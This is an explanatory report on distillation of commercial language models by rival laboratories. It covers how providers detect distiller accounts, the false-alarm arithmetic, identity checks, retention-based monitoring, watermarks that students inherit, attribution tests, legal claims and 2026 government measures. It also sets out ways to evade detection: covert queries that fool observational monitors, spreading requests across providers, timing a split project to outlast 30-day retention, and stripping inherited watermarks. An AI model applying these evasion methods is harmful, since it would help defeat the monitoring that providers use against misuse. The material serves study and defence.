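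To find accounts run by the same operation, a provider can start from one suspicious prompt. It removes the parts that change, such as the dataset, and searches for other accounts that have sent the same template. It then adds any accounts that paid with the same cards. If activity on the new accounts also rises and stops at the same times as on the old ones, they probably belong to the same operation.

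Shared payment methods, identical behaviour and coordinated timing linked DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic took these patterns as a sign that software was spreading the work among the accounts to get more answers through without attracting attention. Moonshot used several types of account and different access routes, which made the connection harder to see.

The agencies suggest some signs that a provider can check for on a single account. These include a subscriber using far more than the price would normally buy, a new account going straight to its maximum usage, and one person's account having the traffic of a large company. These checks would catch a subscription that a whole team shares, but not an account that sends seven requests a day.

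A distiller can avoid some of this by spreading its requests among providers, so that each receives only part of the pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore share information about distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. In February, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms had already confirmed some of Anthropic's attributions. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities. This sharing harms privacy less than pooling prompts would, because a list of suspicious network addresses reveals much less about innocent people than their conversations would.

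### Most alarms may be false

Like the checklist monitor Magnet, a detector of distillers will flag many innocent people if the accounts it looks for are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 is copying the model, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million accounts, 100 are copying and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 honest customers. The chance that a flagged account is really copying is

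90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

A provider that banned every flagged account would ban 11 honest customers for each distiller.

The share of flagged accounts that are guilty depends heavily on how common copying is. If one account in 1,000 were copying, 47% of the flagged accounts would be guilty, and if one in 100 were, 90% would be. The detector is therefore more useful on groups where distillers are common, such as newly created accounts. Anthropic found that distillers most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened its checks on them.

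Evidence that links accounts can also make an unreliable detector useful. Say that 80% of the distillers share a payment method with several other flagged accounts, but only 1% of the honest customers do. If the provider bans only flagged accounts that share a payment method in this way, it catches 72 distillers and about ten honest customers, so 88% of its bans are correct. It misses 18 distillers that the detector had flagged, which is a reasonable trade-off.

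This assumes that the two signs are independent for honest customers, but they often aren't. A university course may have 200 students who send nearly the same prompt on the same evening from accounts that one department pays for. A company testing a new product will send thousands of prompts from one template, and so will a safety researcher. Some customers even have permission to distill, since OpenAI and others offer tools for it, as CNAS points out. A provider has to know its customers fairly well to tell these cases from theft.

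The companies have published little about how often they get this wrong. Anthropic's figure for its classifiers against reasoning extraction is less than 0.1% of requests, but the share of customers affected can be much higher. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one. A provider can refuse a request because of one alarm, but it would be foolish to close an account for the same reason.

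新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, says that OpenAI closes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated groups, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. When OpenAI detects one account, it removes the whole network connected to it. The article calls this 连坐, an old word for punishing people along with their associates.

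A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025 would raise 500,000 false alarms a week, many times the number of accounts OpenAI closes. This suggests that OpenAI requires more than one alarm before it bans anyone. We can't tell from these figures how many bans were mistakes. If 5% of 20,000 weekly bans were, 1,000 honest people would lose their accounts every week, some of them only because they shared a network or a reseller with a distiller.

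The amount of data distillers obtain would be a better measure of success than the number of bans. A large number of bans could mean that OpenAI has got better at finding distillers, or that distillers have got better at opening new accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI aims to make distillers get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, which is more realistic than stopping them altogether.

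### Queries that look innocent

A distiller who knows what a monitor looks for will try to avoid triggering it. In *Covert Learning*, a theoretical computer science paper, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved that an outsider can learn a great deal about some simple models by choosing queries that look completely random to anyone watching.

Suppose a model takes a string of ones and zeros and reports whether certain secret positions, say the first and third, contain an odd or even number of ones. An outsider could test whether the first position matters by submitting 1000, but a monitor might flag such a tidy query. So she picks a random string, 0110, and submits it along with 1110, which differs only in the first digit. The model returns "odd" and then "even". The answer changed, so the first position must be one of the secret ones.

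Either query would look random by itself, but a monitor that compared them would notice that they differ in only one digit. To prevent this, Canetti and Karchmer mix each real query with a secret selection of earlier random queries and add a few random errors. The outsider knows what she mixed in, so she can work back to the answer she wanted, with some noise. The monitor would have to find the selection, which amounts to solving a large set of odd-or-even equations without knowing which few are wrong. This problem is known as learning parity with noise. Cryptographers believe no computer can solve large cases in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved it.

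They extended the method to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn decision trees in general from random examples, but an outsider who can choose her queries can do it. A provider might therefore have hoped to catch her by watching for chosen queries.

An observational defence examines a customer's queries to decide whether the customer is trying to extract the model. It should let honest customers through and stop extractors. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves that no efficient observational defence can do both if the model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size and honest customers may send random queries. The proof assumes a strong version of the belief that learning parity with noise is hard.

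Neither result applies directly to language models. Nobody has shown that a commercial language model resembles a moderate-sized decision tree, and its honest customers don't send random strings. A disguised query of the kind in the proof would be gibberish, so it would stand out from ordinary traffic. The theorem also covers only what a provider can infer from the queries themselves. The provider can still see how many there are, who paid for them and when they arrived, which were the clues used to identify DeepSeek.

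In practice, a distiller hardly needs cryptography, because many of the answers worth training on are answers to ordinary questions, like the harmless chemistry that Kaunismaa and colleagues used. A reseller could also store the answers to its customers' questions and sell them to a laboratory. The provider couldn't detect this second use from the prompts, because the customers wrote them for their own reasons, so it would have to recognise the reseller. But a laboratory that relied on this would be limited to whatever the customers asked, and couldn't direct the questions at the skills its own model lacked.

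### Identity checks and vetted access

If distillers depend on thousands of accounts, a provider can make accounts harder to get. In April 2025, OpenAI started asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. Singh reported at the time that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the stricter current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and must present an original, physical document and, if asked, take a selfie. Businesses may have to supply official records such as a tax number.

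Verifying 24,000 organisations in a year would take 24,000 willing people under the new rule, compared with 6,000 under the old one. That is a serious obstacle for a laboratory working alone, but perhaps less so for a reseller that can pay strangers to complete the checks with their own passports and faces. A reseller can also use accounts that somebody else has already verified. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases in which people misused Claude with credentials taken from business customers, which are hard to detect unless the provider can recognise abnormal behaviour.

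OpenAI requires identity checks only for certain products, models and programmes, and someone who fails a check keeps the access they already had. This spares ordinary users trouble, but it also lets distillers use some models without showing ID. Stricter rules would shut out honest people whose documents have expired or come from countries whose documents OpenAI doesn't accept. OpenAI says its staff can't overrule a failed check, so some people with a good reason to use a model won't be able to get access.

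Identity checks would also help monitoring systems that review a user's history, because limiting each person to one account makes it harder to split a forbidden project across several accounts with the same company.

A provider can require more than proof of identity for access to the riskiest abilities. OpenAI's security-testing programme, Daybreak, has two kinds of access, Blue and Red. OpenAI may verify applicants before admitting them, and it lets them test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to analyse. Large companies may go through a separate review of the whole organisation.

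Anthropic separates access by product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially in cyber security and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that these safeguards let the company offer Fable to more people. They can be strict for the public because professionals who need the blocked answers can apply for access elsewhere.

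Vetting also makes monitoring easier because it leaves fewer false alarms to investigate. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms among a million accounts but only two among 2,000 vetted organisations, and the provider's staff can phone both. Excluding the public from a small set of dangerous abilities is therefore much more practical than identifying every bad customer of a general service. But a provider learns from vetting only who is applying and what they say they want. Vetting can't prevent an approved tester from later attacking a system they aren't authorised to test, or an attacker from using a tester's stolen password.

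All these checks put some customers off. A company that asks for a passport before the first request will lose customers to one that asks only for a payment card. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that the leading American companies had had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

### Monitoring and privacy

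Monitors have little history to search when a customer has a contract for zero data retention. Some customers have good reasons to insist on one. A bank may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their financial records, and a law firm may be handling privileged documents. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still store such a customer's data where it has to for legal reasons or to combat misuse. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but it is harder to work out the purpose of a series of requests from scores than from the text.

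On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering full zero data retention for its most capable models and began requiring every business that used them, including through other companies' clouds, to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Its reason was that its classifiers can detect some attacks, such as espionage campaigns or a jailbreak tried in hundreds of variations, only by examining many requests together.

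Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. Its staff can't normally read the stored conversations. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The system deletes all other conversations after 30 days, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

Keeping requests for 30 days gives a monitor only a short history to check. An account that sends about seven requests a day for 90 days never has more than about 220 of its 670 requests on file. Someone who splits a dangerous project into parts can wait a month between them, so that each part is deleted before the next is sent. Keeping the data doesn't prevent copying either. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, even though Anthropic had applied the 30-day rule to that model from the beginning.

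Many companies in regulated industries couldn't use a model on these terms. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the alternative was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software still examines a rolling window of traffic, but the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. When the software finds signs of serious misuse, it alerts the customer, whose staff investigate.

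OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August. The content stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can unlock. Automated systems search related requests for patterns. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the type of activity and how serious it is. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

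Both systems suit a bank that worries about a dishonest employee, a stolen password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank wants to catch these as much as the provider does, and it knows far better which behaviour is normal. The systems are less suited to catching distillation, because the customer may be the one doing it. A front company for a laboratory would learn from its alerts which behaviour had been flagged. OpenAI would also receive a warning, but its staff would have to decide, without reading any prompts, whether to close the account.

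Separate storage could also make it harder to link accounts. The repeated template that reveals a distiller may appear only a few times in each customer's records, and neither company has explained whether its software can compare different customers' records. This is probably a small gap for now. Providers offer zero retention only to customers they have approved, and the campaigns that the companies have described ran mainly on fraudulent accounts, whose owners could not have negotiated a privacy contract.

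## Can a developer trace a copy and stop its use?

Closing a distiller's accounts doesn't take back the answers it has already collected or stop it from training a model on them. To act against that model, the developer first has to show where the model came from. The developer can hide a mark in its own answers and look for that mark in the suspected copy, or compare the two models' writing.

### Marking text

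*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that makes a model favour certain tokens. Before each token is generated, software uses the preceding token and a secret rule to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logits of the green tokens. With δ = 2, the model picks a green token over an equally likely red one 88% of the time. But a red token that had a 99.9% probability before the change still has at least 99.3% after it. The watermark is therefore weak in predictable text, such as "Obama" after "Barack" or much computer code.

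Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. The detection score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is how many are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, the score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which would happen by chance fewer than two times in 100,000. A threshold of 4 wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. In one test with 200-token texts, it caught 98.4% of the marked ones.

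Anthropic says that Claude models released after August 2, 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses a secret key to run a knockout tournament between them. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm the watermark without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but refusals spoiled the planned comparison, and an unmarked open model could produce a pattern just as large. Better evidence came from one of two older models, which developed the same pattern after Anthropic began marking them. A watermark this hard to detect is hard for distillers to avoid, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the key.

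### What a student inherits

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the words the watermark favors. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls such text "radioactive". The researchers had one Llama model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed these with unwatermarked ones in various proportions, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture.

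The trace is faint because the student learns the preference only for tokens that follow word sequences from its training. Suppose it picks green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 200 tokens would score about 0.3 on average, and a score of 4 would take about 40,000 tokens. To test a student behind an API, Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens.

The test prompts the suspect model with marked text, so any model that repeats words from its prompt will seem to have the mark. Before the researchers excluded such repetitions, the test wrongly detected the mark, with near certainty, in models that didn't have it.

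The table shows how much of the student's training text had to carry the mark for the test to detect it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm.

| Access to the student | Developer knows which answers the student may have trained on | Developer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Text only, through an API | 1% | About 10% |

If a developer's answers went through resellers, the developer usually won't know which ones were used to train the student model. A company that mixes one provider's answers with other models' answers and its own data could easily keep that provider's share of the training data below 10%.

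Further training weakens the trace. In one case, after the student trained on human-written text, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from one in a quadrillion to one in 100 million, which is still very strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students lost their watermark when fine-tuned on ordinary text. Both results can be right, because a trace too weak to detect in one text may still be detectable across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

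A student also learns a watermark less well if the green list depends on several preceding tokens instead of one, because it meets each combination less often. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that with longer combinations, the inherited watermark was undetectable even in samples of a million tokens. They also showed that a determined distiller can remove an inherited watermark while the student keeps what it learned. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens its watermark uses, so outsiders can't judge how well it would pass from Claude to a student.

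### Marks made for catching students

Ordinary watermarks are meant to identify text, and a student inherits them only by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to teach the student a mark instead of making it worse. Their method raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to

q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one

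where q is the probability that a small proxy model gives the token and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "add" 60%, "sum" 10% and "combine" 30%, and the first two are green. L is then 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. An ordinary watermark would raise "add" and "sum" equally. This one mostly raises "add", which a student is more likely to learn.

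In the hardest setting, the student was of a different type from the proxy and only its text was available. The method detected 55% of 100 marked students, compared with 24% for an ordinary green-list watermark. It raised no false alarms on 100 unmarked students, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The trace also weakened as the marked share of the training text fell. This is a problem for Xu and colleagues' suggestion that a provider mark only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, because a student may also train on many unmarked answers.

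With marks this strong, the teacher solved only 67% of the maths problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8% for the same teacher without marks, on a corrected version of the same test. The set-ups differ, but a loss of around 20 percentage points would be far too much for a commercial model.

Ma and colleagues avoid this loss by having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning and insert an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", into 10% of the traces. The developer later prompts the suspected copy with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers "666". Each entry in the table gives the result of 100 attempts.

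| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The teacher's accuracy rose to 91% because the much larger rewriting model also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The mark survived when the researchers paraphrased the traces before training and when they deleted the words around every equals sign. Both steps made the student worse at maths.

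The results are impressive, but the student models were small, and the tests assumed that the distiller didn't know the phrase, even though it would appear 80,000 times in a set of 800,000 traces. Companies that hide their models' reasoning would also have to put the phrase in the summary or the answer, where it would puzzle customers.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes another watermark that student models inherit. Its detector flagged about 80% of the texts written by students of watermarked models and at most 1.4% of those written by students of unmarked models.

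Meta's researchers have published the most thorough tests so far. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for the direction in which marked text pushes a model's weights. They take a small model that has never seen the watermark and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more probable. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under many decoy keys, remove the changes that unmarked models also produce, and compare what remains. If b of M decoy keys match the suspect at least as well as the real key, the probability of such a result by chance is

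p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

With 999 decoys, the real key has to beat them all to bring p down to 0.001.

At that false-alarm rate, the method detected 79% of students with the shortest watermark window and 45% with the longest of three. Sander and colleagues' detector caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The trace remained detectable after the student was compressed or trained with reinforcement learning, but further fine-tuning on unmarked text could hide it from anyone without the weights. The largest student had 8.2 billion weights. A developer that tested 1,000 models that were not copies would wrongly flag one on average at this threshold.

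### Comparing two models' answers

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that a watermark can't protect answers that a distiller collected before the developer introduced it. For example, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came before its August watermark. A developer needs a test that works without a watermark for exchanges like these.

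The obvious test is to measure how probable the suspect finds the teacher's answers, but some answers are easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

Suppose a model's loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions, while its loss on teacher B's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The new version still predicts B's answers better, but it has improved more on A's, so the test picks A.

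This method identified the right teacher almost every time for 19 student models that the researchers had trained themselves. The simpler test was right 29% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two. The method needs a suitable earlier version and the probabilities that both versions assign to the text. Commercial APIs now rarely return these probabilities. The method also assumes that the student had only one teacher and that this teacher is on the list of candidates.

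Real models rarely have such simple histories. When Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek's R1. If R1 had learned from an American model, that match wouldn't show whether Alibaba had copied the American model directly. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test for whether two models derive from the same one, but the test assumes that nobody has modified the suspected copy to evade it.

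A model that names another company as its developer is not necessarily a copy, though people often take this as proof. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. The 11 included models from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) explains that general training data can cause such errors because it contains many references to popular models. A web page containing a ChatGPT conversation may be enough. A model that names its own developer may still be a copy, since a distiller can replace the teacher's name before training.

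### What a lawsuit would have to prove

Even a perfect watermark test would prove only that the student model learned from marked text, not who collected the text or whether they broke any rules. A laboratory might have gathered it from public web pages, or hired people to write examples who used Claude without the laboratory's knowledge. The developer would still need its account records to connect the laboratory to the queries. It would also need to let an independent expert use the secret key, or the court would have only the developer's word for the result.

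The simplest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. A laboratory that bought outputs from a reseller can say that it never accepted the terms, and someone who downloads the student model has no contract with the teacher model's developer.

A trade secret claim doesn't require a contract, but the information must be secret, which is hard to argue for answers that a company sells to the public. The claim is stronger for hidden reasoning traces. American law allows reverse engineering but forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, so the fake accounts would help the developer's case. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether answers extracted this way qualify as trade secrets.

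Copyright looks even less promising. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so an answer that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights the company has in an answer. And AI companies that defend their own training on books and websites as fair use would find it awkward to argue that training on their models' answers isn't.

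Just Security suggests that the law against unauthorised computer access may fit fake accounts better than trade secret law does, and CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud. But a prosecutor can't easily bring someone in China to trial, and a civil judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets within the court's reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard such networks are to police, since their operators can start again under another company name.

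### Government measures in 2026

The US government began to treat distillation as a national security problem in spring 2026. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The bill had not become law when CNAS described it in June. On April 23, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy said in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns", and promised to share information with American companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI gave companies more of that information in their September advisory, which carries no penalties.

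Just Security argues for penalties because bans and classifiers cost distillers too little to change their behaviour. According to CNAS, one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses. Just Security proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

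This would make it harder for them to buy chips, but might not stop an American provider from answering their questions. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently count API access to a model as an export that the list controls. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, and the agencies still named it among the distillers in September 2026.

Both publications therefore recommend that the president issue an emergency order. The order could forbid American companies to provide AI services to named laboratories, and later freeze the laboratories' assets and bar them from doing business with Americans. Just Security warns that China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't quickly replace. It also recommends that each step include clear conditions for lifting the penalties.

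CNAS also wants the government to confirm that companies may share signs of distillation without breaking competition or privacy law. That confirmation would be useful even if no laboratory changed its behaviour, and would carry much less risk of a trade dispute.

### Is distillation wrong?

Distillation is a standard way to make AI models. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, used it to make smaller versions of its own premium model, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies complaining about distillation, says every method in its brief also has harmless uses. It objects to training that breaks a developer's terms or licence, and to copies that lack the original's safeguards.

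Critics reply that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security concedes that American laboratories may have broken many websites' terms, but argues that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and that American courts can hold American companies responsible. It adds that the government has its own reasons to keep these abilities from China's military.

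The fraud argument is good, but it concerns how the laboratories got the answers, not what they did with them. If a laboratory bought the same answers openly in a permitted country, there would be no fraud, only a breach of the terms. A writer whose book helped train Claude without permission could reasonably ask why Anthropic's terms deserve more respect than her copyright. The military argument applies to particular buyers, so it wouldn't justify stopping an American university from training a small model on Claude's answers.

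The accusations also serve the accusers' interests, though this doesn't make the accusations false. The benefit extends beyond the debate over chip controls, because terms that forbid training a competitor protect a company from American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

### When the copy is public

Courts and governments have the most power over a student that runs only on its owner's servers. A judge could order the owner to shut it down, and sanctions could cut the owner off from customers and computing power. These measures are much less effective once the owner has published the student's weights, because other people can run their own copies.

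Others can also train new models on the published student. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from the result. They may not be breaking any agreement, since the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised, and the licence for DeepSeek's R1 expressly allows it. If R1 learned anything from OpenAI's models without permission, thousands of people may since have copied it under that licence.

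Even if a watermark survived all this, the developer might find it in a hospital's transcription tool or a student's hobby project, built in good faith on a model that someone else had trained improperly. The developer could prove where the model's abilities came from, but it would have little claim against the people using them. A court can order the original publisher to take the model down, but most people who have already downloaded it will never hear about the order.
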